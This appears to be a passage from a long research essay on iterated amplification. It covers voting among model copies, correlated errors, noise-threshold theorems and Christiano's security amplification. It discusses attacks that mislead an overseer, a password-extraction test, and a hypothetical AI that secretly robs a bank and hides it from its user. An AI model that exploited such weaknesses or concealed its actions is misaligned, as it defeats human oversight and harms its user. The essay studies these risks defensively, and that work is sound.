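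None of the difficulties that Christiano raised applies to this puzzle. Each move has one right answer, so exact matching can stand in for agreement. The strategy in the prompt and the written-out position serve as the consensus state, so any copy can take over from any other. The task was also split in advance. Meyerson and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on multiplying long numbers, which is closer to amplification. Some copies proposed ways to split a problem in two, other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

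### One writer and several checkers

Voting can also work when there is no single right answer, if the copies judge a proposal instead of each producing their own. Watts and Sokol (2026) tested such a scheme in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One copy writes a response and n other copies decide separately whether it is acceptable. If fewer than k approve, the writer starts again. This can work even if there are thousands of different good responses, as long as the checkers approve good responses more often than bad ones.

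In the first of two tests, GPT-4o mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials, and checkers approved 21% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. In the second test, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. The bot revealed the password in 11 of 50 trials, and checkers approved 18% of leaks and 95% of safe replies.

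Watts and Sokol then ran the scheme with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 responses in each test. The failure rate fell to 15.6% for maths, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer, and to 3.2% for the password. They predicted these figures in two ways. The simpler method treats all bad responses as equally easy to catch and predicted 15.5% and 2.2%. The other allows some bad responses to be more convincing than others and predicted 17.2% and 4.2%. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the simpler method yields the reported predictions only with a threshold of three. With four, it would predict 3.7% and 0.4%.

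In the password test, more leaks got through than the simpler formula predicted, and a leak that convinces one checker is likelier to convince the next. Watts and Sokol prove that failures can become exponentially rarer as spending rises if the response that checkers approve most often is safe. They concede that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible responses is enormous. They estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the maths test and 160 times as much in the password test, but they extrapolate this from a few dozen responses. The estimate would be invalid if checkers approved even one unsafe response outside that sample more often than any safe one.

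### How often copies make the same mistake

Voting, like averaging, removes only the mistakes that vary between samples. How many vary depends on how evenly a model's mistakes are spread across questions, which researchers can measure.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to accept factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated how closely the hidden scores behind two votes move together, from 0 for unrelated scores to 1 for identical ones. For repeated samples from the same model, the median estimate was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority vote of three such samples lowered the average loss, which combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, by only 0.001.

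Li and Hai also give a formula for the error that remains however many voters take part. If each voter is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the remaining error is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time and a correlation of 0.84, this is 0.56%, so even an unlimited number of copies wouldn't quite halve the failure rate. The invented example above needed more than three halvings per round. The figure is only a rough guide, because the formula describes a simplified committee and the models in the study were far less accurate than 99%. But it suggests that the R in Christiano's condition may have a low upper limit when the voters are copies of one model and vote without talking.

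Copies can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 students put graduate-level science questions and competition maths problems to models of the GPT-4.1 family, 50 times each. In 77% of cases on the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Agreement was still somewhat informative about accuracy, more so for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini than for the largest model. Some of the agreement reflected the order of the answer options, an error that shuffling them could expose.

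Developers can try to make the copies differ. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* suggests rewording the question for each voter. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned voters different reasoning strategies on competition mathematics, and reports that the idea, though intuitive, was wrong. The paper gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are equivalent to, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Here ρ is the correlation between the errors themselves, which is a different scale from Li and Hai's. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

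Using different models helps somewhat. Li and Hai found average correlations of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, and on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more, even across companies and designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that some of this comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts nearly every model.

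Large mixed panels have done poorly as a result. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, were worth about two independent voters. On one dataset the panel was right 72% of the time, where independent voting would have reached about 94%. The dataset deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. An overseer who could tell which model to believe would gain a great deal there, and Christiano's scheme requires honest agents to have this skill. The voters in these studies answered separately. If they argued first, one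 voter might correct a mistake the others share, or persuade them to make one.

Voting can sometimes drive the error rate toward zero even when voters' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if each voter is more likely right than wrong on every question, the majority still converges on the right answer, and correlation only slows it down. Move 10,241 was such a case, because the right answer remained the most popular and eventually won. But on many of Ding's science questions the most popular answer was wrong, so more votes would only have confirmed it.

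The questions that reach individual copies in iterated amplification should be closer to the moves in the puzzle, since splitting a task is meant to make each piece easy. But if there is even one piece in a thousand that most copies get wrong, voting can't bring the average failure rate per piece below about 0.1%.

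## What do threshold theorems for unreliable machines say about amplification?

Amplification multiplies failures and voting removes some of them, so the outcome of many rounds depends on which effect is stronger. Computer designers met the same problem in the 1950s. John von Neumann asked whether a machine can calculate reliably when every part sometimes fails in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956).

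Von Neumann's machines consist of small parts he called organs. Each takes in a few yes-or-no signals and sends one out, which is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other organs. One example is a memory that keeps a pulse going round a loop. On every pass the organ in the loop may invert the signal, which multiplies the memory's advantage over a coin flip by 1 − 2ε. If ε is 1%, the memory is right 57% of the time after 100 passes and 50.1% of the time after 300. Von Neumann worried less about incorrect results than about irrelevant ones, because the output eventually has nothing to do with the input.

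### A majority vote with an unreliable counter

His remedy was the triple calculation and majority vote on which Christiano modelled reliability amplification. In von Neumann's machines a majority gate takes the vote. It outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on, and it is as unreliable as any other organ. Suppose each of the three results is wrong with probability p, independently. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the wrong result has a majority with probability

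Θ = 3p² − 2p³.

The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

p′ = (1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

Three such outputs can go into another majority gate, and so on. If ε is 1% and the first results are wrong 20% of the time, the error rate falls to 11.2%, 4.4%, 1.6% and then 1.07%, and settles at 1.03%. It can't fall below ε, because nothing checks the last gate. If ε is 20%, voting makes the results worse. An initial error rate of 1% rises to 20%, 26% and then 30%, and keeps rising towards 50%.

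The switch happens at ε = 1/6. To see why, let a = 1/2 − p be the advantage over a coin flip. Substituting this into the recursion gives

a′ = (1 − 2ε)(3/2 − 2a²)a.

A perfect vote multiplies the advantage by 3/2 − 2a², which is at most 3/2. The gate's own noise then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, the noise factor is at most 2/3, so the advantage shrinks at every vote, whatever its size. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a short proof by another route. Apart from p = 1/2, the error rates that a vote leaves unchanged are the solutions of (1 − 2ε)p² − (1 − 2ε)p + ε = 0, which has two distinct real solutions only if ε is below 1/6. The error rate settles at the smaller one, roughly ε + 3ε².

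This limit applies to a gate whose three inputs ought to agree. A gate that does useful work combines signals that may correctly differ, so a single wrong input can spoil the output, and its error can reach ε + 3p. Von Neumann therefore alternated working gates with correcting ones. He could prove that this arrangement keeps errors under control only for ε below 0.73%, although he noted that more rounds of voting would allow a higher ε. The arrangement was also impractical, because the number of organs triples with each step in the longest chain. A chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ organs, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

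Multiplexing, a scheme that needs fewer components, sends every signal down a bundle of lines. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its lines are active and no if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. An "executive" organ performs the operation and degrades the bundle slightly. A "restoring" organ then takes votes among randomly mixed lines, which pushes the active share back towards 0% or 100%. With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines in fewer than one in a billion. In iterated amplification, the amplification step corresponds to the executive organ, and the vote has to do the restoring.

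### Exact limits for noisy formulas

Later work made von Neumann's limit exact for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate feeds only one other. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that formulas of three-input gates can compute any yes-or-no function reliably if ε is below 1/6, but not if it is 1/6 or above. For formulas of two-input NAND gates, which output no only when both inputs are yes, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper with the same title, found a limit of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) extended that limit to all formulas of two-input gates. The claim that it also holds for circuits in general is a conjecture.

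Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, solved the case of gates with any odd number of inputs k. The limit is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · B),

where B is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. This gives 1/6 for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven. "Reliable" has a weak meaning in all these results: the output must be better than a coin flip by some fixed margin, however long the calculation. A machine whose gates fail 8% of the time is on the right side of von Neumann's limit, but its majority votes still settle at an error rate of about 10.7%.

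### The quantum threshold theorem

Quantum computers revived the problem because their basic units, qubits, are far more fragile than transistors. Peter Shor first showed how to compute with faulty quantum parts, but his method needed error rates that shrink as the calculation grows. In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, Aharonov and Ben-Or showed that a calculation can be any length if the error rate stays below a fixed threshold. According to *Fault-tolerance threshold for a distance-three quantum code*, several groups had the underlying idea independently. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek also proved a threshold result, as did Kitaev.

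The method begins with a code that spreads one logical qubit over several physical ones and corrects any single fault. A protected operation then fails only if at least two faults occur close together. If each physical operation fails with probability p, the protected one fails with probability at most Cp², where C depends on the design of the circuit. *Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerance* explains that this lowers the failure rate if p is below p_t = 1/C. Above p_t, the extra operations add errors faster than the code removes them.

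The designer can then encode each of the code's qubits with the same code, a technique known as concatenation. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* works through the levels. The second level has an error rate of C(Cp²)², or C³p⁴, and a seven-qubit code then uses 49 physical qubits for each logical one. After L levels the error rate is

p_t (p / p_t)^(2^L).

Suppose C is 100, so that the threshold is 1%. If the physical error rate is 0.1%, four successive levels reduce it to one in 10,000, one in a million, one in 10 billion and then one in 10¹⁸. If the physical rate is 2%, the first level raises it to 4% and the second to 16%, and the third fails completely.

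The threshold depends on the type of noise, the available operations and the code, according to the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019). Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated their threshold at about one in a million. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, proved a threshold of at least 0.00273% for one noise model. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) gave a threshold between 0.5% and 1.14% per gate for a code laid out on a two-dimensional grid. Some optimized simulations suggest a threshold as high as 5%, but at that error rate existing methods might need a million times as many gates and qubits.

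*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) showed the effect in hardware. The experiment stored a logical qubit in surface codes of increasing distance, which is the smallest number of faults that can corrupt the stored state without detection. Larger codes do worse when the physical error rate is above the threshold, but here each increase of two in the distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. A distance-7 code on 101 qubits reached an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of correction. The experiment tested only storage, not calculations with the logical qubit.

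### A toy threshold for amplify, vote and distil

The same reasoning applies to iterated amplification with a vote in every round. The following model is an illustration and comes from no source. As in the naive recursion, an amplified answer that depends on N calls fails with probability about Nε, and distillation adds new failures at a rate δ. But the overseer now produces three amplified answers and takes a vote, which fails if two of them are bad, with probability about 3(Nε)². The next model's failure rate is therefore

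ε′ = 3N²ε² + δ.

A rate that stays the same from round to round must satisfy 3N²ε² − ε + δ = 0, so

ε = (1 ± √(1 − 12N²δ)) / (6N²).

These solutions exist only if δ is at most 1/(12N²), which is 1/1200, or 0.083%, for N = 10. When there are two, the lower is stable because nearby rates move towards it, while rates above the upper one keep rising. If δ is 0.05%, the lower solution is 0.061% and the upper is 0.272%. The table starts one model just below the upper solution and another just above it. The last column starts with a perfect model, but its δ of 0.1% is over the limit.

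| Round | δ = 0.05%, start at 0.25% | δ = 0.05%, start at 0.30% | δ = 0.10%, start at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238% | 0.320% | 0.100% |
| 2 | 0.219% | 0.357% | 0.130% |
| 3 | 0.194% | 0.433% | 0.151% |
| 4 | 0.163% | 0.612% | 0.168% |
| 5 | 0.130% | 1.17% | 0.185% |
| 6 | 0.101% | 4.18% | 0.202% |
| 10 | 0.062% | near 100% | 0.346% |

The model that starts at 0.25% recovers, and the one that starts at 0.30% collapses. The perfect model's failure rate rises slowly for ten rounds, reaches 8.8% in round 14 and then shoots up in a single round. To a developer who stopped measuring after round six, the process would look nearly stable. The formula slightly overestimates the chances of failure, so with exact probabilities both collapses would come a few rounds later.

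Voting greatly reduces failures if δ is small enough. In the earlier example with ten calls, no vote and a δ of one in 10,000, the fifth model failed on most questions. With voting, the failure rate settles at 0.0103%, but each answer takes three times as many calls. The limit on δ is inversely proportional to the square of N. The 2018 experiments used between three and ten calls per answer, for which the limit is 0.93% at three calls and 0.083% at ten. An overseer who made 100 calls would need δ below one in 120,000.

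The model also recovers from a smaller range of error rates than von Neumann's machine. His gates fail with the same probability ε at every depth, so with good enough gates a stored signal recovers from any error rate below one half. In iterated amplification the components come from the previous round, so a bad round leaves worse components for the next. For N = 10, the model cannot recover from a failure rate above 1 in 300, even if distillation is perfect.

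### Do models trained from one another meet the assumptions?

The toy model assumes, as von Neumann did, that faults are independent. He made this assumption for simplicity and called it unrealistic, since real failures depend on one another and on the state of the machine. He also warned that with feedback, where a line's output returns to the same organ, the machine "remembers its mistakes" and errors can grow instead of cancelling. He therefore mixed the lines at random before each vote. Distillation is this kind of feedback loop, but mixing the copies of a model doesn't help because they all have the same weights.

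A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction c of an amplified answer's failures are mistakes that all three answers share. The vote can't remove these, so

ε′ ≈ 3N²ε² + cNε + δ.

If c is 1/N or more, the middle term alone is at least ε, so no low failure rate is stable, even with perfect distillation. For N = 10, one shared failure in ten is enough. At one in twenty, the tolerable distillation error is only about a quarter of what it would be with independent failures. Measurements put real copies far above these levels. Under Li and Hai's formula, no number of copies could quite halve a 1% failure rate, which implies that c is above one half and that failures would grow more than fivefold per round. That estimate is rough, but it would have to be more than five times too high for c to be below one in ten.

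A threshold can exist even when faults are correlated, and the proof by Aliferis and colleagues covers noise models with correlations in space and time. But such proofs still need many simultaneous faults to be much rarer than single ones, and a mistake in a model's weights puts the same fault in every copy. Google's hardware had a mild form of this problem. With repetition codes, a simpler design that reached distance 29, performance stopped improving because of correlated errors that occurred about once an hour, or once in 3 billion cycles, and more redundancy would not have helped. A language model's shared mistakes occur much more often than that.

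Threshold theorems also need a discrete correct state. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) requires the correcting operation to have at least two stable states, each of which attracts nearby signals. Von Neumann pointed out that a system with a single stable state can't store anything. The puzzles of 2018 and the Towers of Hanoi meet the requirement because a vote can return to the one right answer, but a judgment of how much night buses matter does not. Suppose the original overseer would give them a weight of 0.35 and three drifted copies give 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30. Voting selects the middle value, 0.29, and does nothing to move it back towards 0.35.

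Error correction can work on continuous quantities. Qubits vary continuously, but measuring a code's checks turns a small deviation into either no error or a definite one. This works because the designer has defined the valid states. An overseer could do something similar by writing down a rule, such as "every district has a bus at least once an hour until 2 a.m.", that later copies can check word for word. The rule would preserve only the part of her judgment that she managed to write down.

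A quantum engineer knows the code in advance and can run checks that reveal a fault without revealing the data. No one has such a code for open-ended questions, although some tasks have partial checks, such as the question mark the 2018 shortest-path program uses for an impossible first step. Work by Tan and colleagues suggests that such flags are valuable. Letting two-input gates send a third signal to mark an error raised the tolerable noise to 1/6, from 8.9% with only yes-or-no signals. The closest equivalent for a language model is to train it to answer "I don't know", which helps with errors it can detect but not with confident mistakes.

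The threshold also depends on knowing how often the gates fail. Hajek and Weller's proof that computation can be reliable with failure rates up to 1/6 assumes that gates fail at exactly the stated rate. Their term for this is "reliably unreliable". If the rate is only an upper limit, the critical value lies between 8.4% and 1/6. A model's failure rate varies from question to question, and developers can only estimate it from samples.

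Threshold theorems cover some adversarial faults. The bound of 0.00273% allows for "adversarial independent stochastic noise", in which faults strike at random but an adversary decides what damage they do. Christiano's ε-close agent is similar, since it behaves adversarially with probability ε. But someone attacking iterated amplification can choose where the faults fall by choosing the input, and one bad input breaks every copy that reads it. Formulas can survive faults placed by an adversary if each faulty gate only passes on one of its inputs unchanged and the adversary breaks fewer than a third of the gates on any path through the formula. The theorems also give the adversary no way to persuade the correcting gates, whereas a bad copy that is cleverer than the others could persuade them to accept its answer.

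A machine with one output line is no more reliable than its last organ. Multiplexing avoids this limit by ending in a bundle of lines, which something outside the machine must then read. In Google's experiment, an ordinary computer did the reading, and ordinary computers make errors so rarely that engineers can ignore them. Iterated amplification also has a reliable vote counter, because counting approvals takes only a short program. But each round ends in distillation, which turns the corrected answers into a single model with failures of its own.

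## Can inputs that reliably mislead the agent be made harder to find?

Voting does not protect against an attack, because nearly every copy fails on the same input. Christiano illustrates this with copies of himself. One day in a million, he might feel an urge to watch the world burn, and the other copies could overrule the one that felt it. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the team and ten copies read it, they would all be persuaded.

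Christiano's proposed defence, security amplification, combines copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy, and repeats this in every round. He described the idea in a 2016 essay and sketched a formal version in 2018.

### Security as the difficulty of an attack

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the agent behaves badly, rather than by how common such inputs are, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A model that fails on one question in a trillion is vulnerable if an attacker can find that question, but safe in practice if the search would take too long.

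Training can find misleading inputs even without a human attacker. When developers train a model to win an overseer's approval, the training process searches for outputs that score highly, and the highest scores may come from outputs that trick or threaten her, or that exploit a bug in the software she uses to give her judgments. A model that learned to imitate her would tend to inherit the same weaknesses.

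Each round must multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. Suppose that finding one on the first model takes a million attempts. If each round added another million, an attacker would need 21 million attempts after twenty rounds, which takes only 21 times the computing power. If each round doubled the difficulty, the attacker would need about a trillion. The defender's computation per answer would stay roughly the same, because distillation turns each round's slow group back into a fast model.

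The method needs a reasonably secure agent to start with, just as voting needs a reasonably reliable one. Christiano thinks a careful human is secure enough, since other humans can't reliably exploit one. He says the method removes weaknesses that come from the human, but the learning process adds others that need separate remedies. He also says it doesn't protect the overseer from the model she is training, because every round includes a distillation step in which she has to judge that model's outputs safely.

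### How meta-execution hides the input

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for answering a question without letting any copy see the whole input. Copies work with messages, which are short texts containing pointers to other messages or to other copies. A copy can read the text of a message but not the things its pointers lead to. It then has four options:

- follow a pointer and look at one more piece;
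- create a new copy;
- send a question to a copy and read the reply;
- finish by writing its own reply.

Each action uses part of a fixed budget, and a copy that asks a question must give some of its budget to the copy that answers. Messages never change. When a copy answers a question, the system also keeps the earlier version of that copy, which hasn't seen the question. An attack that corrupts one version therefore leaves the other intact, but the corrupted version's reply can still do harm.

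Meta-execution could prevent the error in the transit example, where the layout of a risk table convinces the model that the risks are low. The copy in charge sees only "What are the risks in [report]?", where the brackets mark a pointer. It asks another copy which sections the report has. Another copy finds the table, and a separate copy reads out the number in each cell. No copy sees the layout, so it can't mislead any of them.

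Only the copies that read the smallest pieces see exactly what the attacker wrote. The others see messages written by copies that try to choose wording no copy will mishandle. An attacker has to get past that effort as well. Christiano examined three types of vulnerability and claimed only that it was plausible this would make attacks much harder.

### A phrase that breaks the agent

In his first case, an agent fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". It doesn't know about the weakness, so it can't watch for the phrase. Revealing the text letter by letter wouldn't help either, because the agent might guess the rest of the phrase and fail before reading it.

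In meta-execution, separate copies of the agent each read one word of a sentence and answer questions about that word. Other copies use pointers to work out the sentence's structure, for instance that it denies that someone is doing something. The group could then understand the sentence without any copy putting its words together.

A copy could still write the phrase in a later message. Christiano proposes that copies choose their wording partly at random, so that an attacker can't reliably make them produce one unusual phrase. The phrase will still sometimes appear by chance, especially in a long computation, but voting can reduce failures that happen by chance.

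This defence works only if the phrases that mislead the agent are unusual. An agent that failed on a common phrase such as "one more" would be too insecure to start with. Reading every document word by word would also be very slow, but repeated rounds avoid this. One round can make the agent safer at handling sentences by splitting them into words, and the next can split long documents into sentences.

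### An argument that convinces at every level

Splitting up words doesn't help against an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano expects human arguments to make a sensible agent's beliefs more accurate on the whole, but he worries that arguments from a much more intelligent source might persuade the agent of almost anything.

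He proposes judging the argument indirectly. A copy of the agent decides how to handle a question of the form "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without opening the pointers, rather than reading the premises and conclusion together and relying on intuition. Other copies carry out the steps, and the agent then reviews a record of how it reached its verdict and judges whether those steps should have convinced it.

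This check can go wrong in two ways. A step may contain something misleading, in which case the group can split that step further, much as it split sentences into words. Or the record itself may be misleading, so that a bad chain of reasoning looks good in outline. The group can then examine how it judged the record, how it judged that judgment, and so on.

An attacker might construct an argument that still convinces the agent at all of these levels. If such an argument exists, the difficulty of finding it limits the agent's security, however many rounds follow. Christiano called this a possible obstruction, though he found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also wondered whether such an argument would really be unreasonable, since the agent would approve of all its reasons for being convinced.

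The weakness of this reply is that the same judge works at every level. Suppose an overseer trusts confident experts too much and accepts an argument because an expert is confident about it. When she reviews her reasoning, she finds that she relied on a confident expert, and approves. Reviewing the review gives the same result. More levels of review would help only if she judged her reasoning by better standards than she used when reasoning.

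Christiano thought a different failure was much more likely, in which copies could not evaluate arguments in this piecemeal way at all and would have to read them whole.

### An intuition with no visible parts

People make some judgments by intuition and can't explain how. Christiano imagines questions that someone can read in twenty seconds and answer at once, without being able to add any detail. Most of these answers may be right, but an attacker could make a decision depend on one of the bad ones. His example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally.

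The copies can't inspect how the intuition works, but they can use it carefully. They can ask the question many times with different details, look for reasons to distrust intuition in this type of case, and compare the reaction with those to similar cases. They can also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. If a thought experiment makes the agent feel that some action is extraordinarily important, that counts in the action's favour but doesn't settle whether to take it.

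Changing the details of an input exposes errors that depend on the wording, just as shuffling the answer options could expose some of the errors in Ding's study. An intuition that is wrong in every version would still go undetected. Christiano was unsure whether that should count as a vulnerability, since no test available to the agent would reveal it. But an intuition can be wrong even if nobody inside the system can tell, and human intuitions are least trustworthy in situations people have never encountered.

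Christiano pointed out that people can test much of this by playing the part of the copies. They could check whether they judge arguments at least as well in pieces as whole, or whether they can reach decisions without ever seeing a particular idea that an adversary is trying to show them. He had tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, and was more optimistic about the idea afterward but unsure whether it was practical in the short term.

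He later added a note to the essay saying that the general approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution on its own clearly can't work. Few others took up the approach. A commenter on the essay searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" and found one passing mention in three years.

### How complex is a question?

Meta-execution lets copies work on pieces, but it doesn't guarantee that the pieces are safe. Christiano's 2018 sketch tried to set out when they would be safe. Suppose every question has a measurable complexity, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single agent. The group splits questions into simpler ones until it reaches foundational questions, of complexity k⁰ or less, that it can't simplify further. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, the foundational questions are all too simple to contain an attack. The group can then answer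 a question that would have corrupted any one member, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on the individual. Each round would build a group out of the previous round's groups, making the simplest attack more complex again.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines a person picking a question at random, using any of the well-meaning methods that might occur to them. They might type random characters, think of an event in their life, or divide all possible questions into categories and flip coins to choose among them. Half of the time, they pick a random question and then pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, its complexity is

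k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and a question of complexity 20 comes up about once in a million draws. Making a question harder to find by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to k.

Splitting makes progress only if a subquestion Q′ is less complex than the question Q it came from. Many questions may lead to the same subquestion. "When did [a] happen?" could come up in asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Call these parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose each has N subquestions. The process can produce Q′ by choosing to sample a subquestion (probability 1/2), picking a parent Qᵢ (probability µ(Qᵢ)), and picking Q′ from its N subquestions (probability 1/N). Adding up all the parents gives

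µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The inequality is strict because the person could also reach Q′ by other methods. Suppose Q accounts for a share s of the parents' total probability. That total is then µ(Q)/s, so µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q)/(2Ns). If s is at most 1/(2N), Q′ is more probable than Q and therefore less complex.

In Christiano's example, N is 16 and 2N is 32. Someone who saw only the subquestion must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question, so each subquestion must discard about five bits of information on where it came from. Discarding six bits would make it at least one bit simpler than the original question. "What does a kilometre of tram track cost?" easily meets the requirement because it could come from thousands of questions. "Is the following 300-word argument sound?", with the argument attached, discards almost nothing and could be more complex than the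 question that prompted it.

Christiano thought the actual situation was better than this calculation suggests. The method requires only one route to Q′, and a subquestion that is much simpler than its parent may be likely to come up through other routes. Real questions also come from a distribution, which increases the number of possible parents for each subquestion.

He wrote that there was "no way" this definition was the right one. He thought a better version would need the links between subquestions and questions to form a small-set expander, a network in which any small group of points has most of its links leading outside the group. Otherwise, an attacker might find a small family of hostile questions whose subquestions come up only within that family. The pieces of such a question would together reveal nearly as much about it as the question itself, so they would stay complex.

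### Are the simplest questions safe?

The scheme also needs evidence that k⁰ is below kᴬ. Christiano suggested searching for simple attacks on a careful overseer by brute force. A person who writes one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He suspected that a little deliberate effort would uncover attacks between 10 and 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so he judged that a team could check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He would be surprised if they contained one, and thought the overseer could probably be strengthened against any that turned up.

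He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear. How much a clean test of 10⁸ questions would prove is a separate statistical problem. The scheme would also need its foundational questions to fit within the tested range. A set of 10⁸ questions corresponds to about 27 bits, and 10³⁰ to about 100. If questions could not be split below 40 bits, the testers would have to cover about a trillion of them, ten thousand times as many as he thought feasible.

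A range of 10⁸ questions allows only two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, and 10³⁰ allows about seven. Ordinary English is more predictable, so one commentary on the method estimates that these ranges allow roughly 10 to 38 words of typical text. A copy that can safely read only ten words at a time can't take in a whole paragraph or a consultant's report.

### The overseer who forgets French

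Restricting the overseer to such small questions takes away some of her abilities. In an example that Christiano credits to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the method, a translator has learned French from many sentences paired with their English translations. She can translate a sentence by reading it, but she can't explain how, so nobody can divide the skill into parts. If no copy of her is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

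Christiano proposed to go on splitting tasks anyway. He called the result an impoverished overseer, who can respond to only the billion or so most common questions. Developers could in principle replace her with a table of her answers. This gives a test of the proposal, because a problem that can't be solved by consulting such a table many times can't be solved by any number of copies of her working together.

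Some skills may survive in another form. Christiano tried a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate between AI systems, in which two players argue about what an image shows. A player who says it's a cat because it has pointy ears must support this with simpler claims, such as that two lines meet at a certain angle. If the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, a judge looks at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily, and he concluded that amplification could probably classify images by following the same claims in reverse. But three games among a few researchers are weak evidence, and translation has no obvious equivalent of a pixel that would settle a dispute.

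For skills that don't survive, Christiano hopes the system can learn to use outside sources, such as human translators, and store what it learns. Dai saw a dilemma in learning from people. Asking them large questions risks corrupting them and then learning from the corrupted people, while asking only small questions misses the knowledge the system needs.

Dai also argued that being helpful may be a skill like translation, which people use largely without knowing how they do it. They work out what a request means, what the other person would object to and how to leave that person in control. An overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. Dai's example was an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, without knowing that this goes against its user's morals.

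Christiano called the bank example a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it expected the user to object. He thought that would be easier to rule out than misunderstandings. He didn't expect the core, the set of simple questions that everything else depends on, to start out good at spotting ambiguity, but he hoped it would become more competent with amplification while staying corrigible. Dai later acknowledged that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible". Dai's point about literal-mindedness still bears on whether such a system would be useful.

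Dai also asked why anyone would need humans for this. If each person handles fragments mechanically, like a transistor, the developers might as well write the program themselves. Christiano answered that such a program might work but be far too slow to run, and amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. He also argued that a human who answers small questions can still express much more than hand-written code.

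Larger pieces would preserve more of the overseer's skills but give attackers more room. In a critique published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the general objection that he couldn't find one consistent choice of details that made Christiano's whole scheme work. The size of the pieces seems to be one such detail. In a later discussion, one researcher doubted that an overseer restricted to tiny inputs could compete with other AI systems, and preferred to let copies see more and filter out harmful inputs. Another participant recalled that Christiano was evenly divided between large and small pieces.

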